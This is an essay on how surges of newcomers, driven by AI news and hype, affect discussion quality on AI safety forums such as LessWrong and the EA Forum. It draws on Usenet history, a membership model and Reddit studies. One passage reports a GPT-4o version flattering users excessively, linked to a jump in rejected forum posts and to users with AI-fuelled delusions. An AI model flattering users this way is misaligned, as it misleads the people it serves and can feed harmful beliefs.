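# How Sudden Influxes of Newcomers Affect AI Safety Discussion

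## AI safety's public forums and the problem of sudden growth

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Its most technical branch, AI alignment, covers how to build systems that reliably do what people want. Researchers publish papers, but they also debate publicly on a few internet forums, mainly LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum.

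Public interest in AI comes in bursts, and so do new members of AI safety forums. An influx is a sudden rise in the number of people joining a forum, large relative to the number already active. Newcomers have not yet learned the forum's norms, the mostly unwritten expectations about how to argue and what to have read first. Veterans tend to fear that the discussion will get worse, a fear internet users have voiced since at least the 1980s.

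### The three forums

LessWrong is the oldest of AI safety's public forums. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded it in 2009 as a community blog about rationality (habits of thought that make beliefs more accurate and decisions better). Readers vote on posts and comments, and each author's votes add up to a running score called karma. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on the site, Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction around 2013 and another leading author, Scott Alexander, moved to a personal blog, and by 2015 activity was a fraction of what it had been. A full-time team relaunched LessWrong in late 2017. In 2021 that team became Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that now runs the site.

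The same team launched the AI Alignment Forum in October 2018 for technical research. All posts there also appear on LessWrong, as they have since *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018). Anyone with a LessWrong account can comment on the LessWrong copy, but only approved members can comment directly on the Alignment Forum.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs the EA Forum for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The forum covers AI risk alongside global health and animal welfare. It works much like LessWrong. For example, authors on both sites can moderate the replies to their own posts, as a staff member explains in the comments under *How to use the Forum*.

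All three look a little like Reddit, with its votes and nested replies. But Reddit has many thousands of communities, mostly run by volunteer moderators, whereas paid staff run these sites and expect contributors to have done some reading. X favours short posts in a single stream that covers every subject, while a typical LessWrong post is an essay. In academic peer review, a journal's editor sends a paper to a few chosen specialists, who can stop it before anyone else sees it. Forum authors usually publish first, and any reader can criticise the work afterwards.

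### Why the field leans on them

The Alignment Forum's founders chose this order on purpose. They wrote, in a passage reproduced on the EA Forum, that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. By 2018 they thought an online forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

Private conversation was the main thing the forum replaced. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure says that in 2017 an outsider could barely enter the field through public material, or needed more than 200 hours to do it. The ideas circulated in conversations with a few core researchers. Lightcone estimates that by 2020 many people could find a way in by spending 20 to 30 hours with the best LessWrong posts. Rohin Shah of DeepMind put the improvement in teaching materials at "0.1 to 3 out of 10", a large gain that still left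 them with a low score.

Lightcone has reason to stress its own importance when asking for $2 million, so a comment it reprints from Eli Rose is better evidence. Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety work, calls LessWrong and the Alignment Forum the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of AI safety research agendas. In 2023 Rose's team surveyed about 350 people who it thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks, and asked what had helped them most. About 40 named LessWrong among their top four influences, about 45 named Yudkowsky's writing, and about 125 named the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the most of any influence. Rose warned that such a survey is poor at detecting harm because the people who answer it are the ones for whom things went well.

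Many AI safety researchers learned the subject on its public forums and still test ideas there. In physics, a bad argument that catches on in an online forum still has to get past journals, textbooks and university departments. Alignment has fewer of those filters, though a peer-reviewed journal, *An Alignment Journal*, is now being set up.

In late November 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that activity on LessWrong had risen four- to fivefold since 2017, with many measures peaking in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT and an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* magazine. A larger burst followed in 2025, when nearly twice as many people visited as in the year before and the volume of new submissions more than tripled, although AI-generated text made up much of that increase. The growth was at least partly intended. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Lightcone's lead developer, Oliver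 Habryka (2018), listed making it easier for new people to start doing alignment research among the core goals. A forum that teaches a field needs newcomers, so the concern is how many it can absorb at once.

### The September that never ended

The standard warning about growth comes from Usenet, a worldwide system of text discussion groups older than the Web. Every September, new American university students got their first internet accounts and started posting. They asked questions that the regulars had answered many times, passed on chain letters and broke the local etiquette. Wendy Grossman's *net.wars* (1997) records that the regulars told them to read the FAQ, a file of stock answers that volunteers maintained for each group, usually without telling them how. In Motherboard's *It's September Forever*, Dave Fischer, a Usenet regular at the time, recalls that veterans urged new users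 to read for a week or two before posting, and that those who posted anyway were "flamed into submission", which meant being abused in public messages. After a few months the students had learned or left, and the groups settled down until the next autumn.

Then commercial services began connecting their customers. Delphi, which had about 100,000 subscribers, opened a gateway in early 1993. America Online (AOL), which had a million, followed in 1994, bringing the largest group of new users the network had yet had to absorb. These companies signed people up all year round, so the regulars no longer had a quiet season to catch up. In January 1994 Fischer joked that September 1993 would go down in history as the September that never ended. "Eternal September" now means any influx that a community never absorbs.

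The effect of an influx depends on how fast newcomers arrive compared with how fast the regulars can teach them. Suppose the regulars can teach 100 newcomers a month. If 500 arrive in September and nobody arrives after that, the regulars will have taught everyone by the end of January. If 150 arrive every month, the number still untaught grows by 50 a month for as long as the flow lasts. Eventually the untaught outnumber the regulars and learn how to behave from one another, which changes the group permanently even though no single month brings as many as 500 people.

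This may not describe Usenet well. AOL opened its gateway on 28 February 1994, weeks after Fischer's joke, as the historian Kevin Driscoll (2023) points out in *Do we misremember Eternal September?* The best-known version of the story, the entry *The September that never ended* in a glossary of programmers' slang called the Jargon File, says that AOL's users arrived in September 1993 and nearly overwhelmed the old-timers. Nobody in Fischer's thread mentioned AOL; they were recalling earlier panics over gateways to other services, which had been running since the late 1980s. AOL's software also caused some of the newcomers' bad manners. It made it hard to quote the message one was answering, and it was slow to display new posts, so people sent them twice.

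The case for a decline rests on veterans' memories. Fischer no longer trusts his own memory of an enlightened early Usenet, which he attributes mostly to "rose-tinting and confirmation bias". Driscoll blames Usenet for not making room for the newcomers, who built communities elsewhere on the Web. Sudden growth also doesn't always harm a community. In *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, the Community Data Science Collective found that NoSleep, a horror-fiction group on Reddit, largely held together as it grew from roughly 240,000 members to over two million in a year.

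### LessWrong's alarm of 2012

Ten years before ChatGPT, LessWrong members already saw Usenet's history as a sign of what could happen to their own site. In *Call For Agreement*, Epiphany (2012), a pseudonymous member with web-development skills, asked whether the site needed better protection against "cultural collapse" and offered to write the code for free. About 300 people were registering each month, compared with 600 to 1,000 who posted. Epiphany asked what would happen if 900 people registered every month for several months.

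The figures are less alarming than they look. By Epiphany's own count, more than 13,000 people had registered in under three years, so most of them were not posting in any given month. The proposal also described a danger that can arise without a surge. People with unusual interests start a forum, and slightly less unusual people like it and join. They in turn attract an even larger group who are a little closer to the mainstream. Each wave gets on well enough with the one before it, but the founders end up among people unlike themselves. The third danger Epiphany described was trolls, who drive good members away.

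Luke Muehlhauser, whose approval the plan needed, was unconvinced because members could already vote down bad contributions. Epiphany answered that newcomers could vote too, and would vote down the veterans once they were in the majority. One commenter thought LessWrong was far more likely to become an echo chamber than to be diluted by newcomers, because new arrivals faced an enormous reading list, and wanted lower barriers to entry. Another agreed that dilution was possible but doubted that it would destroy the site.

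LessWrong did decline steeply soon afterwards. The EA Forum's history attributes this largely to LessWrong's best-known authors taking up other projects. Growth may have helped push them out, but that history gives no evidence of it. The influx Epiphany had feared came a decade later. In April 2023, the site's moderators wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that recent arrivals seemed to have been drawn by AI rather than by any particular standard of argument, and they tightened the rules.

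### What "worse" can mean

People who argue about whether a forum has declined often mean different things by "decline". Suppose a forum gets 20 posts a day, five of them excellent, and an influx adds 40 more, three of them excellent. Average quality drops because the share of excellent posts falls from 25 per cent to about 13, but the number of excellent posts rises from five a day to eight. The veterans are writing as well as before, so the drop in average quality is due entirely to dilution, meaning a change in who is posting.

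What readers see also depends on how the site sorts posts. A chronological list will show mostly weak posts, but a good ranking could show the eight excellent ones and bury the rest, leaving readers better off than before the influx. As volume grew on LessWrong, Lightcone decided that a plain list of recent comments no longer worked for nearly all readers, including its own head, who reads the site for about two hours a day. It built a feed meant to select what each reader wants, but admits that the feed still shows too many old posts and too little current discussion.

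Accuracy is also separate from clear writing and votes. Members can write clearly, vote for one another's posts and all be wrong about the same thing, which is the danger in an echo chamber. A newcomer who clumsily points out the shared mistake lowers the average quality of the writing but makes the discussion more accurate.

A burst of new posts does not necessarily lower the average score. In November 2025, Lightcone hosted 41 writers who paid to come and publish something every day. They wrote about 212 of that month's 748 LessWrong posts, and their posts received an average score of 50 from readers' votes, compared with 27.8 for all others. These were keen writers in a structured programme, not a random sample, and votes measure what readers liked rather than what was correct. Still, the effect of an influx depends a good deal on who arrives, as well as how many.

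### Who is speaking

A journal article carries expert signals, which are signs that a contributor knows the subject, such as a university's name, an editor's acceptance or a list of earlier work. Forums remove most of these signals. LessWrong is close to being a flat discussion space, a forum that shows every contributor's words in the same form with little or no mark of standing. A comment from a researcher with ten years in alignment looks the same as one from someone who first heard of the field last week. Karma and Alignment Forum membership are partial exceptions. The lack of signals matters little in a small forum, where the regulars know each other's names, but after an influx most of the names are new.

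Usenet's regulars judged posters by their email addresses. An address ending in ".edu" meant a university and carried prestige, while Grossman writes that one ending in "aol.com" marked its owner as probably too stupid to take seriously. Driscoll found a student about to graduate who asked whether everyone would hate a person posting from AOL. The address showed who provided a poster's internet connection, which was a poor guide to how much the poster knew, but readers could check it at a glance.

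### The claim and its rival

The claim to be tested is that a sudden influx of newcomers makes AI safety discussion worse in at least one of the four senses. Its defenders point to several causes: norms weaken, people vote for whatever is easy to judge, experts become hard to identify, readers can't easily tell how little work went into machine-written posts, and the experts eventually leave.

The rival view is that veterans always think the past was better. In *Growing Pains*, a Stanford lecture on online communities, Michael Bernstein gives the usual complaint as "This was so much better when it was smaller". Usenet's history supports this view. Grossman found that users complained in 1986, when administrators sorted the groups into new categories, and again when Bitnet, an early network of mailing lists, became accessible through Usenet. If people protest at every change, their protests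 after 1993 or 2023 are weak evidence that discussion got worse.

Veterans can be nostalgic about a forum's 2012 posts and still be right about this week's. Testing whether influxes lower quality or nostalgia only makes it seem that way requires comparing posts from before and after a surge, and checking them against posts from similar forums that had no surge. If influxes are the cause, quality should fall in the forums that had a surge and stay about the same in the others. If nostalgia is the whole explanation, complaints will increase while the posts stay much the same.

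## How hype decides when newcomers arrive and who they are

Most surges of newcomers followed an event that put AI in the news, either the release of a new system or a public warning about where AI was heading. People who had never heard of AI alignment read about it, searched for it and reached the same few sites within weeks of one another.

### The waves, 2022 to 2026

In 2021 no major subject accounted for more than 30 per cent of LessWrong's posts. The site's first jump in posts about AI came in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, while most other subjects stayed level. That month Google announced PaLM, a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system that writes text), OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and Yudkowsky published a despairing post about humanity's chances. New training programmes were also starting to produce full-time researchers,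 so recruitment probably explains part of the rise.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, introduced AI to far more people. It reached a million sign-ups much faster than Instagram, Facebook or Twitter, according to Reason's *Welcoming Our New Chatbot Overlords*. Google publishes only relative search volumes, so *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) compared the chatbot with familiar names and found that people searched for it more often than for Taylor Swift.

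The warnings of spring 2023 gave people a more direct reason to visit a forum about AI's dangers than curiosity about a chatbot did. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. On 29 March *TIME* ran Yudkowsky's article, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt.

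In the comments under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator described a series of newcomers since the *TIME* article who called LessWrong's members doomsday cultists. Others accused the members of the Gish gallop, which means making more arguments than an opponent can answer. The moderator thought this was a fairly reasonable first reaction to an extreme-sounding claim, but so many people had already posted it that repeating it added nothing.

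In *LW moderation* (2023), LessWrong's team lead, who writes as Ruby, expected the influx to get worse. Ruby noted that the site ranked well in search results and that many other pages linked to it. The team was debating whether the site's numbers would double or grow fivefold by the end of the year. Ruby also noticed that some long-standing readers were posting for the first time because AI now felt urgent. These readers already knew the site's norms, so a count of first-time posters overstates how many newcomers a wave brings.

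Public excitement about AI can evidently change what a forum discusses without causing an influx, as happened on the EA Forum in 2023. *EA EDA* (2024), a count of that year's posts and comments, found that AI safety was the most common topic from March onward, and attributes this to GPT-4 and the open letter. But members had spent the winter arguing about the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the movement, and total activity fell over the year as those arguments died down.

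LessWrong passed its 2023 peak in 2025. That April the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive and go wrong. Lightcone Infrastructure, which built the story's website, counts more than nine million views and guesses that about 100 million people read or watched something about it, but does not say how many of them went on to LessWrong. The number of visitors to LessWrong nearly doubled that year, while visits and page views rose by about 65 per cent. The average visitor therefore made about a sixth fewer visits and viewed about a sixth fewer pages than the year before, as one would expect if many people came once to look.

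Lightcone says that language models also send hundreds to thousands of people to LessWrong every day, recommending it as one of the best places to talk about AI. This flow doesn't depend on headlines, so it resembles the year-round arrival of AOL subscribers more than the arrival of students each September.

Lightcone attributes a jump in rejected posts in March 2025 to a version of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered its users excessively. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* describes a similar problem on r/accelerate, a pro-AI Reddit community, where moderators were quietly banning people who believed they had made an incredible discovery or created a god.

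For 2026, the best figures come from training programmes. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors, had 31 fellows and seven mentors in its first full-scale round (MATS, *Summer 2022*). About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, and MATS made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). Of those applicants, 569 said they had applied before, which leaves about 1,600 first-time applicants (MATS, *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*).

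MATS's co-director, Kidd (2025), wrote in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* that applications to MATS were growing 70 per cent a year and that applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, were growing 4.7-fold a year. These annual rates can't show whether people came in bursts, and they partly reflect advertising. In 2023 MATS advertised on Twitter and through Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, though it had "yet to see a massive influx" from them when it reported on the campaign.

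The growth did not reach every forum. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), the EA Forum's outgoing head describes the end of a decline in engagement as an achievement of 2025.

### Who comes in a wave

While LessWrong was obscure, people tended to find it through something similar, such as Scott Alexander's blog, the economics blog Marginal Revolution or work in machine learning. People who followed a link from there probably already liked long arguments. In *LW moderation*, Ruby feared that people who came because AI had gone mainstream would be a "worse distribution", meaning that fewer of them would suit the site. The moderators had raised the same worry in their announcement that April.

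This is a selection effect, because how people find a forum determines what they have in common. A long-time reader of Alexander's blog has picked up much of LessWrong's background, while someone who has read one magazine article hasn't, and LessWrong's core readings run to more than half a million words. That person may well ask why we can't just unplug a dangerous computer, which is a sensible question, but one the regulars have spent hundreds of hours on. The newcomer may be as clever as the regulars and still have nothing to add for some time.

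The moderators were reporting an impression from reading submissions, and nobody surveyed the arrivals. Members of other communities have also formed firm views about newcomers on little evidence. When Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, launched a World Cup channel in June 2026, many users concluded that the company was trying to attract men. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (Zhou and Zhou, 2026) analysed 262 of their comments. In the 70 that gave both a cause for the change and a response to it, people who blamed the recommendation algorithm mostly favoured technical fixes, while those who blamed other people more often wanted to enforce or teach norms. The sample was small and came from eight busy threads, and the study did not measure whether the audience had really changed. Still, it suggests that members' beliefs about who is arriving may shape how they respond. LessWrong's moderators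 thought the newcomers lacked background, so they asked for more of it.

Training programmes offer a partial check because mentors rate the people admitted. Across four rounds before summer 2026, MATS mentors gave fellows average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and rated roughly 25 to 35 per cent of them highly. Rising applications did not visibly lower the standard of those admitted. But fellows had passed a demanding selection that most forum members never face, and mentors may grade them only against others in the same round. Some veterans complain that recent fellows are good engineers who can't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd replies that most mentors now want people who can run experiments. Better ratings would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ on what makes a good newcomer.

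### Do the waves follow a hype cycle?

The hype cycle is a supposed pattern in which attention to a technology surges, collapses and partly recovers. The research company Gartner draws it as a curve of expectations over time. After a breakthrough, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", where there is more hype than proof. They sink into a "trough of disillusionment" as early users report poor performance and low returns. Then people work out what the technology is good for, and it settles into ordinary use.

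The evidence for the hype curve is poor, so moderators of AI safety forums have little basis for tightening their rules at the peak and relaxing them once the crowd leaves. The technology critic Gerard traces the idea to a passing article by Fosdick in a small-circulation magazine, and Fosdick admits that the observation was never quantified. Gerard adds that promoters of failed technologies like the curve because it implies that a recovery will follow. PrivacyTools' *Gartner hype cycle*, an encyclopedia entry, cites an analysis of Gartner's charts since 2000, which found that few technologies went through an identifiable cycle and that most of the important ones did not appear on the charts early in their adoption. *The Economist* ran its own test in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into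 the trough never recover.

LessWrong's record does not fit the curve either. Attention peaked in 2023 and then rose higher in 2025, when the curve would predict a trough or a gentle recovery. One likely reason is that Gartner's curve describes hopes for a product, which fall when the product disappoints, while fears about AI can grow because the product works.

### Why bold claims keep getting made

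A branch of research called the sociology of expectations better explains why the waves keep coming. Its central idea is that statements about a technology's future have effects in the present. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes how expectations attract interest, steer research and bring in money and allies. Harro van Lente, one of the co-authors, had earlier worked out the steps. Researchers promise that a technology will do something important. If funders accept the promise, they provide money and time. The promise then becomes a requirement, because the researchers must now show progress towards it, and rival groups feel they have to join in or be left behind. Each round of funding gives someone a reason to make another promise.

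A warning can work the same way. People who believe that AI may cause a catastrophe have a reason to fund safety research, take courses in it and read forums about it. For example, Lightcone cites the huge audience of the scenario *AI 2027* in an appeal for donations and claims about 30 per cent of the credit for the scenario's impact. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, thinks its timelines are too short but values it for being specific. A vaguer forecast might have been more accurate, but far fewer people would have read it.

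The theory predicts that people who need attention will tend to make strong, specific claims, and that the claims that reach the public will be bolder than the average opinion in the field. Newcomers therefore hear the field's most dramatic claims first. The warnings may still be sincere and true, since a correct warning attracts resources too. The field also partly causes the influxes itself, since LessWrong's founder wrote the *TIME* article and the organisation that runs the site helped to launch *AI 2027*.

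### What a burst changes, and what stays

The most visible change is in subject matter. Five of six consecutive LessWrong posts from 3 April 2023, in a list that appears with *Is AGI suicidality the golden ray of hope?*, were about AI. On the EA Forum, the older causes grew alongside AI safety. *EA EDA* shows that animal welfare rose from 7.9 to 13.9 per cent of posts during 2023 and global health from 9.9 to 14.7 per cent, while the share of posts about the movement itself fell.

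Bursts of hype also favour people who post quickly. A LessWrong moderator advised people whose first post on AI had fallen short to spend about 16 hours reading and four more thinking about a single open question before trying again. Anyone who wants to join an argument about this week's news has a strong reason to skip most of that work. *EA EDA* makes a similar point about topics, saying that working out an opinion on a nutrition trial takes effort, while it is "very easy to shoot off a scorching hot take about AI".

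Such posts did not always score well. Among EA Forum topics with at least 20 posts in 2023, "Large Language Models" had one of the ten lowest average scores. One of the five AI posts in the LessWrong list, "Superintelligence will outsmart us or it isn't superintelligence", had −4 points, while a more specific one about whether AI would need robots to kill everyone had 53 points and 47 comments. A handful of posts proves little, but these suggest that a burst more reliably encourages people to write quick claims than to upvote them.

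Traffic can fall quickly when attention fades. As engagement with the EA Forum declined after the FTX scandal, its outgoing head recalls being surprised by how little the team's technical improvements helped, even those that had seemed certain to work. Drama drove engagement more than anything else, but it also produced the worst comment sections, and people who came for a scandal had little reason to stay once it ended.

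Changes in what forums discuss last longer. AI safety was still the EA Forum's leading topic in December 2023, nine months after the open letter. People can also keep trying to enter the field. MATS had 569 repeat applicants in a round that left more than 2,000 people without an offer, and Pivotal Research, a similar fellowship, accepts around 3 per cent of applicants. Public forums are among the few places where those without an offer can still take part, so a boom in applications may bring more people to the forums after a delay.

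### The case for the waves

Some newcomers become researchers in the field. MATS says that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security, and that a tenth co-founded start-ups in the area, including Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. These figures come from a recruitment notice, and some of these people would have entered the field anyway. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* says that the organisation has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and that hundreds now work on making AI go well. That is a small fraction, but a few hundred people matter a good deal in such a small field.

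Attention has brought more money to some organizations than to others. MATS (2026) offers each fellow $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, and now runs three rounds a year. After the busiest year in LessWrong's history, Lightcone warned that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million.

Waves of newcomers also bring critics, and a field whose members have mostly talked to each other needs them. The moderator who was tired of hearing about doomsday cults also wanted someone to go through Yudkowsky's list of reasons for expecting disaster and refute individual items. Someone with the expertise to do that is more likely to turn up during a wave than in a quiet month, but so are many people who only want to say that the whole thing is silly.

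"Hype" may also be the wrong word for what draws people in, because it implies that the excitement is exaggerated and will pass. In the United States, polls generally find more people worried about AI than excited by it. Those worried people are a very large pool of possible newcomers, and any new model or magazine article can bring some of them to a forum. Polls can't show that the concern will last, but if it does, moderators may wait a long time for the hype to die down.

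## How newcomers dilute a forum's norms, and what was measured

How far dilution lowers a forum's average quality, and how soon the average recovers, depends on how many people join, how fast members leave and how long newcomers take to learn the norms.

### A model of a forum's membership

Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017), in *Better When It Was Smaller?*, studied Reddit communities that had grown suddenly, and suggested a simple equation for the number of people active in one:

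next month's active users = (1 − *p*) × this month's active users + *c*

Here *p* is the share of active users who leave each month and *c* is the number who join. Membership settles at *c*/*p*, where departures equal arrivals. For example, a forum with 1,000 active users that loses a tenth of them and gains 100 people every month stays at 1,000.

Suppose publicity raises arrivals from 100 to 500 a month and keeps them there, so that the forum grows towards 5,000 users. Suppose also that people count as newcomers for the three months they need to learn the norms. Before the jump, the newcomers are the 100 people who have just joined, the 90 who remain from the month before and the 81 from the month before that. They make up 271 of the 1,000 users, or 27 per cent. Their share rises quickly after the jump.

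| Months after the jump | Active users | Newcomers | Veterans | Newcomers' share | Newcomers per veteran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 271 | 729 | 27% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 671 | 729 | 48% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1,760 | 1,031 | 729 | 59% | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2,084 | 1,355 | 729 | 65% | 1.86 |
| 4 | 2,376 | 1,355 | 1,021 | 57% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 2,874 | 1,355 | 1,519 | 47% | 0.89 |
| 12 | 3,870 | 1,355 | 2,515 | 35% | 0.54 |
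| 24 | 4,681 | 1,355 | 3,326 | 29% | 0.41 |

The number of veterans can't rise until the fourth month, when the first large intake finishes learning. Until then, there are still 729 veterans but five times as many newcomers as before. Suppose half of veterans' comments and a fifth of newcomers' comments are good. If everyone comments equally often, the share of good comments falls from 42 per cent to about 30 per cent in the third month and then recovers.

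The effect of a single jump therefore fades on its own. In the long run the newcomers' share is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which doesn't depend on *c*, so a forum that gains 500 people a month ends up with the same mix as one that gains 100. A burst that lasts only one month has even less effect, raising the newcomers' share to 48 per cent and wearing off by the fourth month.

Sustained growth in arrivals has a longer-lasting effect than a single jump. If arrivals grow by 10 per cent every month, the newcomers' share of the forum settles at about 45 per cent. If the norms take six months to learn instead of three, newcomers make up 47 per cent of the forum before the jump and 82 per cent at the peak. Six months may be more realistic for LessWrong, given how much it expects people to read.

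Lin and colleagues also used their equation to explain why some communities kept growing long after their sudden publicity while others levelled off almost at once. Active users of DataIsBeautiful, a community for charts, tripled in the year after the publicity began, while those of Books fell by 9 per cent. In the model, a community levels off quickly when members leave so fast that departures soon match arrivals. But a forum that loses 30 per cent of its members every month always consists of about two-thirds newcomers, even without an influx. Lin and colleagues offered the model as a guide for further research and did not test it.

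With a learning period added, the model's most doubtful assumption is that newcomers learn on schedule however many there are. Before the jump, about 73 newcomers finish learning each month, or one for every ten veterans. In the fourth month, 365 are due to finish, or one for every two veterans. If ten veterans can still teach only one newcomer a month, they only replace the veterans who leave, so there will still be 729 veterans when the forum reaches 5,000 members, and 85 per cent of members will be newcomers. If ten veterans can teach two a month, the forum recovers, but newcomers stay in the majority for about a year instead of four months. If the influx drives veterans away, fewer people are left to teach.

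Everyone in the model is also equally likely to leave. In reality, people who joined out of curiosity probably leave sooner, which shortens the disruption but means fewer of them become veterans.

### How people learn norms

Newcomers learn norms by copying what they see and by being corrected. *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (Berry and Taylor, 2017) showed with an experiment on Facebook that copying works even among strangers. For five weeks in 2016, people looking at posts on large public pages were randomly assigned to see either the comments with the best feedback from other users first or the most recent comments first.

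Berry and Taylor measured quality with software trained on human ratings. People who saw the comments ranked by feedback did not write noticeably more comments, but their comments were 50 per cent more likely to be high quality. The improvement appeared among people who had previously written poor comments as well as those who had written good ones, so the ranking changed how people wrote and not just who wrote. The standard was low, since a comment counted as high quality if it carried the conversation forward, and many of the poor ones probably just tagged a friend. Still, the experiment involved nearly 26 million people, and because it was randomised, it is much better evidence of cause and effect than observational studies of how forums change.

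In the third month of the example, with nearly two newcomers for every veteran, newcomers would mostly copy one another. The experiment also suggests that a forum could partly defend against this by showing newcomers its best comments, even when most comments are poor.

Some of this learning happens before people post. In *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020) studied political communities on Reddit whose levels of abusive comments differed but stayed stable over time. They compared newcomers' first comments in a community with what the same people had written elsewhere on Reddit. The first comments nearly matched the community's usual level of abuse, while the newcomers' behavior elsewhere stayed the same. This supports the old Usenet advice to read before posting. But learning which arguments a community's members have already answered takes far longer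 than picking up its tone, which a reader can do in an afternoon.

In 2013 Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied how members learn a community's language by tracking the wording of reviews in two communities of beer enthusiasts. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of such research, reports that members first moved towards the community's language and then stopped adapting. *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the study, says they typically stopped about a third of the way through their time in the community, whether they stayed one year or ten. The community's language kept changing after that, so it grew less like the language of long-standing members.

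This gives veterans a reason to feel that a forum has changed even when it hasn't got worse, because they learned the norms of one period and later arrivals learned slightly different ones. The pattern may not be general, though. *All Who Wander* (2015), a study of people who take part in many communities, found that users kept moving closer to each community's language as long as they stayed, and that those about to leave matched it better than those who remained. Sounding like a regular is therefore a poor sign of commitment. It may also be a poor sign of knowledge, since a newcomer to LessWrong could learn its vocabulary in weeks without reading the arguments behind it.

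Correction is more direct than copying, but it takes up veterans' time and can put newcomers off. The Community Data Science Collective points to research on Wikipedia which found that newcomers tend to make poor edits that established editors have to fix. Other work found that people are less likely to contribute again after someone undoes their edits. A forum that corrects every mistake may therefore keep its norms but lose newcomers who would have become veterans.

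### Averages can fall while everyone improves

Changes in a forum's average can mislead anyone who doesn't separate members by when they joined. If ten members' comments grow from 200 to 220 words while 90 new members join and write 150-word comments, the average falls from 200 words to 157, although nobody's comments got shorter. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which every group moves one way but the combined figure moves the other because the mix of groups has changed.

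Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2015), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, found this pattern in more than a billion Reddit comments. The average comment was 14 per cent shorter in 2014 than in 2008, but people who had joined in 2008 were writing comments 16 per cent longer than in their first year. The increase was 11 per cent for those who had joined in 2010 and 3 per cent for those who had joined in 2012. The average fell because each year's new members started with shorter comments and greatly outnumbered the earlier ones.

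Averages can also make members seem to change when they haven't. On Reddit, the average number of posts per member rose with time since joining because the less active members left, and those who remained had been active from the start.

Barbosa and colleagues found that each year's new Reddit members, in their first month, wrote comments about as long as the site's average for the month before. They may have copied what they saw. If so, each intake lowers the average, and the next intake learns from that lower average. The model above assumes that newcomers eventually become like the veterans before them, which would let a forum recover from dilution. On Reddit they did not catch up, at least in comment length. After a year on the site, people who had joined in 2012 wrote comments 18 per cent shorter than people who had joined in 2008 did at the same stage.

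Copying is only one possible explanation. Later members may have been less enthusiastic from the start, and Reddit's karma system may reward many short comments over a few long ones. Comment length is also only a rough measure of effort and a weaker measure of quality, since a short comment that points out a fatal error is more useful than a long one that misses it.

### What happened when ten communities suddenly grew

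When a community grows in the ordinary way, it is hard to tell whether newcomers are changing it or were attracted by changes already under way. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by studying Reddit's default communities, a short list to which Reddit automatically subscribed every new user and which it showed to visitors who weren't logged in. Reddit's administrators chose the list, so a community could gain an enormous audience on a date its members hadn't picked. NotTheOnion, which collects real news stories that sound like satire, went from about 240,000 subscribers to more than three million in a year.

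Lin and colleagues collected more than 45 million comments from ten communities that Reddit added to the list in July 2013 or May 2014. They mainly compared the year before the change with the six months around it and the year after. They expected votes to fall, complaints to rise and the discussion to become more like the rest of Reddit.

The average comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes) briefly dropped by about 0.35 points from a baseline of nearly five, but in the following year it was about 0.3 points above that baseline. Scores were about 0.6 points higher in months when moderators deleted an unusually large share of comments, roughly a tenth or more.

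Lin and colleagues measured complaints by counting comments that contained phrases such as "shitpost" and "stupid post". These fell slightly, from about 1.2 per cent of comments to 1.1 per cent. To see whether the communities were losing their character, they used software that sorts text into topics and compared each community's mix of topics with that of Reddit as a whole. The difference did not change significantly.

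As a community grew, its members did concentrate their attention on a smaller share of its posts. The effect was strongest while the community was small. Lin and colleagues measured this by linking any two users who had commented on at least two of the same posts in a month and examining how the links were distributed.

This crowding affects how people learn, because newcomers whose posts go unread get neither correction nor encouragement for good work. The crowding gets worse if people vote for posts that already have votes. Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with a forum where the visible posts are as good as ever but a growing number of contributors further down the page have no readers.

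### Who did the voting?

Scores may have recovered because newcomers learned the norms and wrote comments that veterans liked, or because newcomers became the majority of voters and upvoted comments that veterans disliked. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate newcomers from veterans, and so can't tell which happened. In the worked example, newcomers are 65 per cent of users by the third month, enough to decide most votes if they vote as often as veterans do.

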